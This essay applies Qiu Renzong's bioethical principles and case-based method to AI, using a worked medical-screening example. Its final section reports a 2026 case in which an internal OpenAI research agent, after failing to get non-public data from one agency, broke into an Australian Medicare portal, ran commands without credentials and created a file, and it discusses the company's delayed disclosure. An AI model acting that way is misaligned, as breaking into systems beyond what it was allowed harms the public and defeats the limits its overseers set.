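# Qiu Renzong on applying the principles and methods of bioethics to AI

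## Qiu Renzong's bioethics and the turn to AI

Bioethics is the study of what ought to be done in medicine, health policy and the life sciences. It took shape in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s and gave researchers a fairly small set of tools: general principles, a requirement that experimental subjects consent, and committees that review research plans before work starts. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed from all of these. Qiu Renzong (邱仁宗), the philosopher usually credited with introducing bioethics to China around 1980, came to AI late and has said little about it directly. Most of what he offers on the subject is in his account of bioethics and his remarks on new technologies in general.

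Qiu, born around 1933, is a senior research fellow emeritus at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He also chairs the academic committee of the Centre for Bioethics at Peking Union Medical College. In 2019 he was directing a second bioethics centre, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, according to Wang's *Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology* (2019). UNESCO gave him its Avicenna Prize for Ethics in Science in 2009, and in 2011 he shared the Hastings Center's Beecher Award with Solomon Benatar. In 1991 he wrote on the Cruzan case, an American dispute over withdrawing life support, and in 2002 he argued that China should recognise animal rights. With the bioethicist Zhai Xiaomei he wrote a textbook, *Introduction to Bioethics* (生命伦理学导论, 2005).

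### How Qiu defines the field

Qiu explained his view of bioethics to general readers in *Bioethics: A New Discipline* (生命伦理学：一门新学科, 2004), an article for the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*. He traces the field to three events. The first was the bombing of Hiroshima. Scientists had urged the American government to build the atomic bomb to shorten the war, but had not foreseen the destruction it caused. The second was the Nuremberg trial of doctors and scientists who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners without their consent, in some cases leaving them naked outdoors in winter to observe the effects of cold. The third was the publication of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962, though Qiu gives 1965), which described the damage from organochlorine pesticides. Their makers had noticed their low acute toxicity but overlooked their slow build-up in living things.

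Only one of these events concerns medicine. Qiu argues that they forced people to accept norms both for doing research and for using its results, so in his account bioethics grew out of a wider worry about science and technology. He also lists causes more closely tied to medicine, including AIDS, the rising cost of care, research scandals and the new power to alter genes and brains. One question he raised in 2004 already touches on computing, namely whether people may have chips put into their brains to strengthen memory and process information faster.

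Qiu's formal definition is narrower than this history. He defines bioethics as the systematic study of the ethical side of the life sciences and health care, including decisions, actions, policies and laws, and says it uses the theories and methods of ethics across disciplines and cultures. "Life" here mainly means human life, and only sometimes animals, plants or ecosystems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bioethics* treats medical, animal and environmental ethics as three main branches of the field, whereas Qiu divides it by where a problem arises: in theory, in the clinic, in research, in policy, or between cultures.

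Qiu distinguishes ethical problems, which concern what people should do, from technical problems, which concern what they can do. How to design a trial that gives reliable results is a technical question, but whether the researchers must obtain the participants' consent is an ethical one. New technology can raise ethical questions that nobody had faced before. For example, when a genetic test shows that a healthy young woman is very likely to develop breast or ovarian cancer, her doctors must decide whether to tell her. Technology can also reopen questions everyone thought were settled. A doctor's duty to rescue used to end with brain death, because the rest of the body died too. Ventilators and artificial feeding made it possible to keep the body going, which reopened the question of when that duty ends.

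By 2015 Qiu had broadened the scope of bioethics. In *Understanding Bioethics* (理解生命伦理学, 2015), an essay that grew out of a talk in Hong Kong, he includes the clinic, research, public health, and the development and use of emerging science and technology. Read literally, this includes AI. Later in the essay, though, the same list ends with emerging *biological* technologies, and his example is human embryo editing, so the broader wording probably shouldn't be given much weight.

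### The principles, consent and ethics review

The Nuremberg Code is the oldest of the tools. The judges in the trial of the Nazi doctors included it in their 1947 judgment as ten conditions for experiments on human beings, the first of which is voluntary consent. Jia (2020), in *Research ethics*, reports a discussion in which Qiu reduces the code to two principles. The first is that research must benefit society, with risks as small and benefits as large as possible. The second is that researchers must obtain consent, which Qiu says involves telling the person everything about the study, helping them understand it, and leaving them free to decide.

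Those steps match the usual definition of informed consent, which is voluntary agreement by someone who has the relevant information and has understood it. A signature alone doesn't meet that definition, and in the 2015 essay Qiu complains of reviewers who make the signed form their goal and never ask whether the process of informing people worked.

In 1979 an American national commission published the Belmont Report, which reduced research ethics to three principles and tied each to a practice:

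- Respect for persons is the duty to treat people as able to decide for themselves, and to protect those who cannot. In practice it requires informed consent.
- Beneficence is the duty to do good, which in research means the best balance of expected benefit over risk. Researchers meet it by assessing risks and benefits beforehand.
- Justice is the fair sharing of benefits, burdens and risks among people and groups. It governs the choice of research subjects.

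The scheme has already spread somewhat beyond clinical care. Chen, the head of human research protection at a Taiwanese hospital, starts the lecture *運用大數據研究的倫理議題* ("Ethical issues in research using big data") from the same three principles and their applications.

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two American philosophers, published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in the same year as the Belmont Report. Their four principles are respect for autonomy (a person's capacity to decide for themselves), beneficence, justice, and non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm). The main change from Belmont is that avoiding harm and doing good become separate duties, which helps when the two conflict. Their approach, which philosophers call principlism, settles moral problems in medicine by specifying and weighing a few general principles. In 2004, Qiu listed respecting people, not harming them,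 benefiting them and treating them justly, "and so on". His list is nearly the same as Beauchamp and Childress's, but it uses Belmont's broader notion of respect, and the "and so on" leaves it open. He does not think that anyone can simply deduce answers from it.

An ethics review committee applies the principles to an actual study. It must approve a research project before it starts and may follow it afterwards. Americans call it an institutional review board, or IRB. Qiu describes a review by outsiders: other scientists, ethicists, lawyers and at least one layperson. China required such committees for clinical trials of new drugs, and in 2007 its Ministry of Health issued rules for biomedical research on people. These are apparently the rules Qiu praised in BioEdge's *Chinese wrestle with bioethics standards* for fitting ethics review into Chinese law while keeping to international principles.

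The Golden Rice trial illustrates what Qiu expects of a committee. American and Chinese scientists fed Chinese children rice genetically modified to supply vitamin A, and a Chinese committee approved the study. In 2015 Qiu asked why the researchers had started with children, when the rules called for laboratory or animal work and then tests on adults. He also asked how they had planned to get consent from parents who distrusted genetically modified food; by his account, they avoided the problem by deceiving the parents. He doubted that China would gain much from the results. None of these questions was new, and he found no sign that the committee understood them.

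Qiu is equally critical of committees that work through a checklist. Some had written several hundred standard operating procedures and checked each research plan against them line by line, hardly weighing risks against benefits. If that were enough, he writes, a computer could calculate the verdict from the procedures and the plan. He considers this absurd. In his view, approving a study is a moral judgement that members with different training and values have to reach by talking to one another.

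The same essay includes a fact that is awkward for this view. Qiu reports a lecture in which the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel said that committees in the United States vary a great deal, and even disagree over whether the same procedure carries minimal risk or far more. Honest judgement would produce some of that variation, but a research subject might reasonably call it luck. Emanuel proposed better training and strict use of eight benchmarks, including social value, scientific validity and fair selection of subjects. Qiu evidently approves of the proposal, so he seems to accept structure as long as it doesn't replace the weighing.

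### Whether the principles belong to one culture

Principles that Americans drew up for American hospitals may not suit everyone. In *導言* ("Introduction"), Zhang (2010) called bioethics entirely Western learning, with individualism and Enlightenment reason at its core, and asked how Chinese thought could connect with it. In *導言：中國生命倫理學* ("Introduction: Chinese bioethics"), Zhang (2012) reports Beauchamp and Childress's answer that the four principles rest on a "common morality" shared by all human beings, whatever their religion or culture.

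Qiu sides strongly with the universalists. He willingly draws on Chinese tradition where it helps, but he rejects the idea that "playing the culture card" is the only course left to Chinese bioethicists. In the 2015 essay he recalls examining a thesis whose argument was that Chinese health insurance was unfair, that Confucians oppose unfairness, and that insurance should therefore follow Confucian thought. Qiu objected that Confucianism had openly defended inequality, so by the same logic China ought to follow liberalism. He thought neither conclusion would help without a study of which policies had caused the unfairness. Other writers had used Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel (器) to argue against selling organs (器官). Qiu replies that the saying is about devotion to the Way, and that even a plain ban from Confucius would not be an argument.

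These examples show that some of his opponents argued badly, but they are not an argument for universal principles. His own argument for such principles in 2020 is mixed. He says the Human Genome Project found that all human groups are alike under the skin, and that this supports Confucius's saying that people are similar by nature and grow apart through practice. But Qiu himself holds that what ought to be cannot be logically derived from what is, so shared genes cannot establish shared norms. His observation that people in many countries accept the basic principles of the Nuremberg Code is stronger support. He also accepts that culture shapes what people object to. *Attitudes Towards the Donation of Human Embryos for Stem Cell Research* (2018) reports that Qiu saw fewer moral obstacles to embryo donation in China than in Christian societies, partly because of Confucian influence.

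### What Qiu has said about AI

Qiu wrote about technology for years before turning to AI. In *高新生命技术的伦理问题* (2001) ("Ethical issues of high-tech life technologies"), he begins by accepting that high technology is unavoidable and useful to China. He warns that globalisation tends to turn everything into a commodity, and that advanced technology easily leads to treating people as objects. This concern could extend to AI, but he is discussing biological technologies such as assisted reproduction. He has also written on two subjects related to AI: big data (大数据技术的伦理问题) and the ethics and regulation of emerging technologies in general (新兴技术中的伦理和监管问题). In 2019 he was corresponding author of a comment in *Nature*, with Lei Ruipeng as first author, on governance after the birth of gene-edited babies in China.

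Qiu refers to AI by name in the forum that Jia wrote up, which *National Science Review* published on 16 October 2020. The neurobiologist Mu-ming Poo chaired it online, with Jia as co-chair. The six panellists were Qiu, Zhai, the philosopher of technology Duan Weiwen, the geneticist Huang Junjiu, the AI scientist Yi Zeng, and Sun Qiang, who led a monkey-cloning programme. Zeng had jointly led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, as Jia's interview *Yi Zeng* (2020) records. That document is a declaration of AI principles, a published list of values for AI with no binding procedure or penalty.

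One question in the forum's abstract is whether principles developed mainly for life-science research can be "equally adopted" in AI. Zeng came closest to answering it. He said that life scientists have guidelines for their experiments, whereas AI needs rules that cover the whole life of a system, from research to use, and that apply to products as well as researchers. Duan wanted assurance that people can interpret an algorithm before it is widely used, and said that regulating AI cannot stop at abstract norms.

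Qiu did not take up the question. His one direct remark on AI came in an exchange about China's voice abroad, when he criticized his fellow Chinese ethicists for not sufficiently examining the ethical issues in AI and other emerging technologies, and said that very few of them appeared at international conferences on AI ethics. "You have no right to speak without investigation," he told the panel, echoing a slogan of Mao's. He was talking about how ethicists should work, and did not judge any AI system or list principles for one.

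Qiu said more generally at the forum that new or emerging technologies, "no matter what they are", first need rules based on ethical inquiry. He calls making these rules before anyone uses the technology "ethical thinking ahead", and it plainly applies to AI. While discussing genome editing, he also said that each emerging technology needs regulations of its own. If that holds for AI, regulators could not just copy the rules for clinical trials. They would have to work out what consent or review means for software, which Qiu does not do himself.

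He did not take it in March 2023 either, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences published his comment on China's new measures for ethics review in the life sciences and medicine. He welcomed the measures' use of "research participants" for people in a study, whom earlier Chinese rules had called "subjects". In his view, the new term affirms their moral status as contributors to science. A different scholar made the remark on the same page about the call to pause ChatGPT's development.

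## What each bioethical principle asks of an AI system

At the forum Jia wrote up, Qiu found two demands in the Nuremberg Code, social benefit at low risk and informed consent. Both carry over easily to AI in outline, though they were not aimed at it. Anyone who builds or uses an AI system can ask whether it does enough good to justify its risks and whether the people it affects have agreed.

The first of the two demands combines beneficence and non-maleficence, and the second is respect for persons, but neither covers justice, which is also one of the usual principles. A study could offer a large benefit at a small risk to people who had all consented and still put most of that risk on one group. Qiu's own list of principles includes just treatment, so only his summary of the code omits it.

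Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic model to screen 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have, and that doctors working without the model find 80% of cases.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| People who are ill | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Cases the model finds | 76 (95%) | 15 (75%) | 91 |
| Cases the model misses | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Cases doctors find alone | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80 |

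The model finds 91 of 100 cases, 11 more than the doctors. But five of the nine cases it misses are in group B, which makes up a fifth of the people. The model is five times as likely to miss an ill person in group B as one in group A.

### Respect for persons and consent

Guidelines for medical AI extend medicine's duty of informed consent. In *Research on ethical risk governance of medical artificial intelligence*, Zhang Aiyi and Yu Zhongguang (2024) compared 30 guidelines from ten countries and international organisations and found seven shared principles. The autonomy principle covers privacy, informed consent and a patient's freedom to choose how much AI is used in their care.

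The hospital in the example would therefore have to tell patients that a model reads their scans, and how well it does so. Telling someone in group B that the model finds 91% of cases would be true but misleading, because it finds only 75% of cases in that group. Qiu's standard of full information would mean giving each group its own figure, and probably offering a doctor's reading to anyone who prefers one.

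Getting consent from the people whose records trained the model is much harder. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital in London gave the AI company DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients for Streams, an app that warned of acute kidney injury. Liu Liu and colleagues recount in *Ethical Risk Identification, Governance, and Foresight of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) that the hospital relied on a legal basis meant for direct care. The British data regulator found that the hospital had neither properly informed patients nor given them a way to refuse. Liu and colleagues add that Chinese law gives people the right to decide about their own information, but that the consent forms patients sign often cover unknown uses. The terms of one health wristband let the company use the data commercially forever.

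A strict reading of Qiu's standard seems to rule out this kind of blanket consent, because no one can fully inform patients about a use that nobody has thought of yet. One alternative is "dynamic consent", where patients authorise each purpose separately, but it depends on being able to reach them years later. Another is to remove names and reuse the data without asking. Liu and colleagues say machine learning can re-identify 60–80% of supposedly anonymous medical records. They cite no study for the figure, and the risk surely varies a lot between datasets, but the risk of re-identification is a reason not to treat anonymity as a substitute for permission.

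According to *New requirements and key points for review for research related to health information data* (Chen Lu and colleagues, 2024), China's 2023 review measures allow researchers to collect, store and use personal information only with the participant's knowledge and agreement. Researchers also need authorisation before passing it to a third party. Qiu welcomed the measures for other reasons.

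Even perfect consent from every patient would leave out some of the people an AI system affects. The article *大数据时代下新的"个人决定"与"知情同意"* ("The new 'individual decision' and 'informed consent' in the age of big data") argues that big data turns consent from an act that concerns oneself into one that concerns others. Someone who shares a medical record helps to build a model that will later be used to sort strangers. Bioethicists already know a smaller version of this problem from genetics, where one person's test can reveal a relative's risk. They have never had a good way to ask everyone affected, and AI affects far more people. Consent can therefore protect the patients being screened fairly well, but it does less for those in the training data and almost nothing for the strangers the model later sorts.

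### Non-maleficence

In medicine, the duty not to cause harm falls on doctors, while for an AI system it falls on the developer and whoever deploys it. They have to find out what goes wrong, and for whom, before patients discover it. The guidelines that Zhang and Yu compared count bias and leaks of private data as harms, alongside physical injury.

Medical AI has often been inadequately tested. Yang Junjie and Zhou Cheng (2023), in *Algorithmic black-box problem in medical artificial intelligence*, report that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 118 machine-learning algorithms for clinical use by 2021. For 84% of them, the developers either lacked adequate validation data or disclosed nothing about the patients in it. Yang and Zhou also worry that doctors will rely too heavily on AI. Doctors complained that IBM's Watson gave baffling and sometimes dangerous treatment advice,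 which an inexperienced colleague might have followed without question.

Qiu's most useful contribution here is *脆弱性* ("Vulnerability", 2004), an essay on technology in general that he first gave as a lecture in Spain in 2003. He argues that illness puts patients in the power of someone who knows more than they do, which gives the doctor both a special duty to help them and an opportunity to exploit them. He takes a general rule from the American bioethicists Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma that where people are unequal in power, knowledge or resources, the stronger side must protect the weaker. His list of technologies that make people vulnerable includes brain chips and genetic engineering but not AI. The rule still fits a hospital that knows about the 75% figure when its patients do not.

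The model doesn't cause the disease, so whether it does harm is hard to decide and depends on what it is compared with. Compared with no screening, it helps group B by finding 15 cases, though it may falsely reassure the five people it misses. Compared with the doctors it replaces, it finds one fewer case in group B. Existing care is usually the right comparison when a hospital changes its practice. If that holds here, the hospital should not replace the doctors with the model in group B. It could use the model for group A and keep the doctors for group B, which would find 92 cases, one more than using the model for everyone.

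Liu and colleagues propose a different safeguard, in which a doctor takes over whenever the model's confidence falls below 80%. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. If it was trained mostly on data from group A, it may miss cases in group B while its confidence stays above 80%, and no doctor would take over.

### Beneficence

A researcher must show that the expected benefits of a study outweigh its risks. For an AI system, the equivalent is evidence that it leaves people healthier than they would have been without it; a high score on a test set is not enough. Sparrow and Hatherley (2025), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, see enormous potential in AI as a diagnostic aid and research tool, especially in genomics and public health. Alibaba tried to realise some of this potential in 2024, when it launched a charitable project in Lishui, in eastern China.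 The project's software searches ordinary CT scans for signs of several cancers, starting with pancreatic cancer. Liu and colleagues present the project as a model for poorly served regions, but they describe only its hoped-for benefits and give no results.

The invented model does well on this principle because it finds 11 more cases than the doctors, but the table leaves out false alarms. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 would face follow-up tests, and the hospital would have to weigh their worry and any complications against the extra cases found.

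The seven principles in Zhang and Yu's comparison don't include beneficence by name. The nearest is a "people-centred" principle that mentions human well-being. People who write AI guidelines may assume that the technology is useful. Qiu reads the Nuremberg Code as requiring first that research be useful to human beings, so usefulness can't be assumed. If AI developers had to meet the same requirement, they would need to justify building a system before discussing how to build it responsibly. This would be awkward in many commercial settings, where the clearest benefit goes to the company.

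### Justice

In his 2004 article on bioethics, Qiu says that we must appeal to justice to settle questions about distributing health care and about racial and sexual discrimination. He adds that the principles of general ethics apply across professions, including engineering. So he doesn't regard justice as a principle specific to medicine that would have to be extended to AI.

This principle requires the hospital to check the model's performance for each group rather than rely on the overall figure of 91%, which much ordinary reporting fails to do. Liu and colleagues would go further and forbid differences in performance of more than 5% between groups in high-risk medical AI. The invented model, with a gap of 20 percentage points, fails that test. But elsewhere in the same paper they suggest monitoring that keeps the *variance* in detection rates below 0.05. The variance between 0.95 and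 0.75 is 0.01, so a regulator who applied that threshold would approve the model. They probably meant the difference in both places.

Detection rates are also hard to measure in small groups. Group B has only 20 ill people, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Liu and colleagues want a bias test on at least 300 real cases before a hospital uses a model. If the testers drew 300 people at random from the screening population, about three would be ill, and quite possibly none would belong to group B. The testers would need to seek out ill people from group B.

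A cap on the gap can also lead to bad decisions. The hospital could satisfy it by degrading the model until it found 75% of cases in both groups, which would miss 16 more people in group A and help nobody. Using the model for group A and doctors for group B would fail the cap, with a gap of 15 points, even though it leaves neither group worse off than before. Some people would accept this arrangement for that reason, while others would say that it denies group B the benefit of the new technology. Qiu's rule about vulnerability at least suggests that the next effort should go into raising group B's detection rate.

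Unequal results can come from what developers choose to predict, as well as from unequal data. In an American case reported in *Science* in 2019, an algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so the algorithm treated them as healthier than they were. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

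Justice also covers people outside the clinic. At the forum, Yi Zeng, the AI scientist on the panel, said that workers who hand over their expertise to machines should receive compensation. Research ethics has no obvious counterpart to that claim, since these workers are neither patients nor research participants.

### Products as well as researchers

Zeng also made the most practical objection to the transfer, that rules for AI must cover a system's whole life, and products as well as researchers. He is right about research ethics in the narrow sense. An ethics review committee might approve the screening study on the figures above, and a second hospital might then buy the model. If half of that hospital's patients belong to group B, the same model finds 85% of cases instead of 91%. But medicine regulates products too. Drug makers need approval to sell a drug, and regulators can withdraw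 it later. Qiu's bioethics also covers clinical practice and health policy, so Zeng's objection applies to copying the rules for experiments, not to using the principles.

A bigger problem is that a regulator may finish reviewing a version that the developer has already replaced. Liu and colleagues put the average approval time for medical AI at 12 to 18 months, while developers release a new generation of large models about once a year.

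China has extended ethics review to AI. The International Bar Association's *How China regulates ethical issues in 'AI+life science'* describes a government opinion under which institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research must have a review committee. In August 2025 the industry ministry published a draft of its *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

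### Explicability as a fifth principle

Some philosophers have responded to the objection that AI is different by adding to the bioethical principles. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls found in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019) that published AI principles largely matched the four from bioethics, and they added a fifth, explicability. Explicability means that people should be able to understand how a system works and that someone should be answerable for it.

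Critics reply that medicine doesn't need a fifth principle. The older principles already require explanation, because a patient needs it to consent and a doctor needs it to avoid harm. This argument is coherent, but doctors have rarely had to use an instrument whose individual results even its makers couldn't explain. A separate principle makes that problem harder to overlook. Its provision on answerability seems especially useful. Yang and Zhou cite an American survey in which 66% of the public held the doctor mainly responsible for an error involving medical AI, while 43.8% of doctors blamed the supplier.

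Models that doctors can understand can perform worse than opaque ones. Yang and Zhou report that in anaesthesia, a simple regression model gives doses that doctors can follow but that are not optimal, while an opaque neural network controls the depth of anaesthesia better. Gerdes argues in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare* that patients and doctors can keep their autonomy if developers validate a model rigorously and explain its results afterwards in terms that suit the situation.

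The screening example supports the emphasis on validation. A doctor could read a convincing explanation of every result and never notice the gap between the groups, which shows up only when someone tallies the results for each group. An explanation might then help find the cause.

### Four differences between medicine and AI development

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the best-known case against applying the principles of medical ethics to AI. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and these had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thinks this resemblance makes the AI principles seem more credible than they should, because the success of such principles in medicine depends on conditions that AI development lacks.

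Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and most work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders. Medicine has a long professional history, with an American Medical Association code that dates from 1847 and standards that the profession rewrote after scandals. AI developers come from many fields and don't agree on what makes a good developer. Hospitals have review committees, professional boards and precedents for turning a principle into a decision, while most methods for building values into software have been tried only in universities. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually go on working.

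Mittelstadt adds that agreement on words such as "fairness" hides disagreement about what those words require. The problem with the 5% cap is a small example of this. Developers are also far from the people they harm, so those who built the screening model may never hear about the five people it missed in group B.

The lack of a shared aim and of accountability is less serious for AI used in hospitals than for AI that prices insurance or advises on criminal sentences. A hospital's doctors already owe a duty to the patients they screen, and Liu and colleagues say that China is bringing diagnostic models under its rules for class III medical devices, the strictest class. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) goes further and criticises the idea that AI is a new moral domain that needs its own principles. If that is right, medical AI already falls under medical ethics, and there is no need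 to transfer principles to it.

Methods for applying the principles are still scarce. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reports that software practitioners generally know the ethical principles but struggle to apply them, partly because the principles conflict. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) accepts Mittelstadt's four differences but still recommends drawing on principlism, because specifying and balancing principles at least gives developers a way to handle these conflicts.

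Qiu's essay on vulnerability, written 15 years before Mittelstadt's paper, suggests another reply to it. Qiu rejects the view that duties to the vulnerable come from a contract, as between doctor and patient. He points out that a mother has no contract with her child, and that even a doctor's duty goes beyond a bargain between self-interested parties. If he is right, AI developers can have duties to the people their systems affect without any fiduciary relationship. But developers may not act on those duties, and Mittelstadt's evidence on this point is strong. He cites a meta-analysis which found that a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless an organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it.

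Defenders of principlism can accept that finding. They argue that principles help create the professional culture in which people take detailed rules seriously, so AI needs both. *P4AI* (2021) even makes enforcement a fifth principle. That seems a category mistake, since enforcement is something one does with principles, but the paper is right to stress enforcement.

### Whether the principles need AI to be a tool

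Zhang Shunqing (2023) raises a more radical doubt in *Ethics of AI-BCI Technology*, an article in a Chinese bioethics journal about linking brains to computers. Zhang argues that the traditional principles can handle the ethical problems as long as AI remains a tool under human control and humans keep their status as subjects, the ones who decide and act. If AI comes to use or surpass human reasoning and so overturns that status, Zhang argues, traditional bioethics no longer applies.

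The reasoning part of that condition is a poor test of whether the principles apply. AI systems now reason well enough to do a good deal of expert work, and a patient screened by one still has the same claim to be informed and not to be harmed. Whether the principles apply therefore depends on the other part, the loss of human control. But losing control would gravely harm people, so non-maleficence gives a reason to prevent it, and the principles would apply at least until control was lost.

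People may also lose their standing as subjects while AI is still only a tool. Jiang (2025), in *The "Shu" and "Dao" of AI in healthcare*, warns from a Taoist viewpoint that overusing AI in medicine could cause this. For example, a doctor who accepts every recommendation has stopped making the decisions, even though the AI isn't making them either.

Zhang's argument is stronger on who has the duties. Qiu's rule requires the stronger party to protect the weaker one, and so far the stronger party has always been a person or an institution. If an AI system became the stronger party, it would have that duty under the rule. Yang and Zhou report that most scholars think AI cannot bear moral responsibility because it lacks free will. On that view, patients would still have their claims, but the party with the power to honour them could not be obliged to. Zhang concludes that bioethicists should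 concentrate now on how people regulate AI's development, while people are still in charge and the duties can apply to them.

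## Reasoning from cases instead of deducing from theory

Someone who knows all the principles still has to decide what to do when two conflict, and Qiu doesn't think any theory can settle that in advance. In his 2004 article, he compares ethical theories to cats and says that no one cat, or one kind of cat, can catch all the mice in the world. In his view, bioethics starts from problems and doesn't try to build a system. Working on the problems also tests the theories, and some fail, while those that pass still do badly on some problems.

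### Qiu's case against deduction

The 2015 essay gives two examples of deduction going wrong. In the first, people reasoned from a ministry's rule on informed consent that doctors should wait for a critically ill patient to die instead of rescuing them. The second concerns the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for research on people, which called for comparing a new treatment with the best existing one. Critics deduced that it was wrong to test a short course of the HIV drug AZT against a placebo in Africa. Qiu objects that African patients had no treatment at all, so the critics were applying the rule without looking at the situation.

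The first example is convincing, because the consent rule exists to protect patients and following it here would have killed one. The second is less convincing. Some opponents of the AZT trials knew that the patients had no drugs, but argued that researchers could have compared the short course with a longer one already known to work, so that nobody needed a placebo. They disagreed with the researchers about what those who run a trial owe its participants, and more facts about Africa would not have settled that.

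Qiu thinks moral judgments need facts, but he accepts that facts alone don't settle what to do. In an example he borrows from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, nobody can say whether a doctor is right to give an injection without knowing what is in the syringe and why the doctor is giving it. But a trial showing that a drug is safe and effective doesn't show that a particular patient should take it, because the patient may differ from everyone in the trial or may not want it.

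He applied the same standard at the 2020 forum when he complained that Chinese ethicists had no right to speak on AI without investigating it. According to Jia's record, he added that they study histories instead of practical issues and "do not even know what is going on". His own remarks on AI do little to meet that standard either.

### The method step by step

Qiu doesn't set out a numbered procedure, but his remarks fit into six steps:

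1. Establish the facts, and separate what people can do from what they should do.
2. List who is affected. Qiu's main concern is for patients, research participants, vulnerable groups and whoever is worst off, and he includes research animals that can feel.
3. Name the duties that conflict.
4. Compare the case with settled ones, asking which differences matter morally.
5. Reach a judgement by arguing for and against each option. Moral intuition can suggest an answer but doesn't count as an argument. Nor does the claim that nobody can stop a technology, which Qiu had heard people make in favour of human cloning.
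6. Revise the rule if it gives the wrong result.

The last step is part of what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting rules and judgements about cases until they fit each other. Qiu says that people should follow the rule in some cases, but that in others a strong intuition or a very bad consequence is a reason to make an exception, use a different rule or rewrite the old one.

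The fourth step is case-based reasoning, or casuistry, which Qiu includes in his list of methods. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Jonsen had been a member of the American commission that produced the Belmont Report, and Toulmin had worked on its staff. The commissioners had very different religious and philosophical views, yet they usually agreed about particular kinds of research, even though they disagreed about the reasons. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people are often surer of their judgements about cases than of the theories behind them.

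A casuist therefore starts from a case that almost everyone judges alike, such as a doctor who experiments on a healthy adult who has refused. The casuist then changes one circumstance at a time. The patient might be unconscious, or the experimental treatment might be the only hope of survival. After each change, the casuist asks whether the original judgment still holds.

Beauchamp and Childress start from principles and apply them to cases by specifying and balancing them. Specifying a principle means adding who must do what, and when. "Respect autonomy" might become "tell patients in group B how often the model misses disease in their group before they agree to a scan". Balancing means deciding which of two duties matters more in the circumstances. They allow a duty to be overridden only if, among other conditions, doing so has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose and no better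 alternative exists.

The Hong Kong philosopher Ellen Zhang reports the standard objection to principlism, that it offers no procedure for deciding what to do when principles conflict. According to Zhang, Beauchamp and Childress replied in later editions of their book that anyone applying a principle must also consider the particular circumstances. That reply is fair, but it makes their method look much closer to casuistry. Casuists also need principles, since they can't tell which differences between cases matter without some idea of what is important. Qiu uses both principles and cases, which seems better than using either alone.

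### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Neither this example nor the judgements below are Qiu's.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then got into the Medicare portal.

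| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
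| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI said in its email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient-level records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that nobody at that stage believed it had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). These reassurances came largely from OpenAI, the company responsible, and investigators were still working out everything the agent had done when Mitchell reported on the case (*Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, 2026).

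The case affected more people than the portal's staff. Services Australia holds data on 27.5 million people, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Even if the agent read none of their records, those people had an interest in the agency learning quickly that one of its servers was open to intruders.

OpenAI had a duty not to harm outsiders and a duty to warn them of a danger it had created. It also had some reasons to wait. A company should check that a breach happened before reporting it, and publicising an unrepaired weakness can help criminals. But the risk of helping criminals is only a reason to keep the news from the public, not from the agency that could make the repair.

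#### Comparison with patient records

Medicine has a settled rule that looking at someone's records without permission is wrong in itself. A hospital clerk who opens a neighbour's file out of curiosity breaks this rule, even if the clerk tells nobody and the neighbour never finds out. By the same rule, the agent should not have entered the non-public parts of the portal, whatever it found there.

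The harm was far smaller than in an ordinary theft of health data. The Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident* describes a 2024 breach that exposed the contact information and health data of about 12.9 million Australians. On 23 June 2026, four days after the Medicare breach, a company that owns general practices learned that an intruder had got into its data. The data stolen from at least 21 clinics included consultation notes and pathology results, according to RACGP's *Medical information stolen in major cyberattack*.

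The cases also differ in intent. A "malicious actor" robbed the clinics, whereas the agent was doing a research task and nobody seems to have wanted it to break in. This clears OpenAI of malice but not of carelessness. It had given live internet access to an agent without the usual safeguards, and the failed attempt on the first government body was a warning that nobody caught.

#### Comparison with a clinical trial

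Clinical trials are a closer comparison for the delay. When a drug causes an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, international guidelines give the company running the trial seven days from learning of it to tell regulators, and fifteen days for other serious and unexpected reactions.

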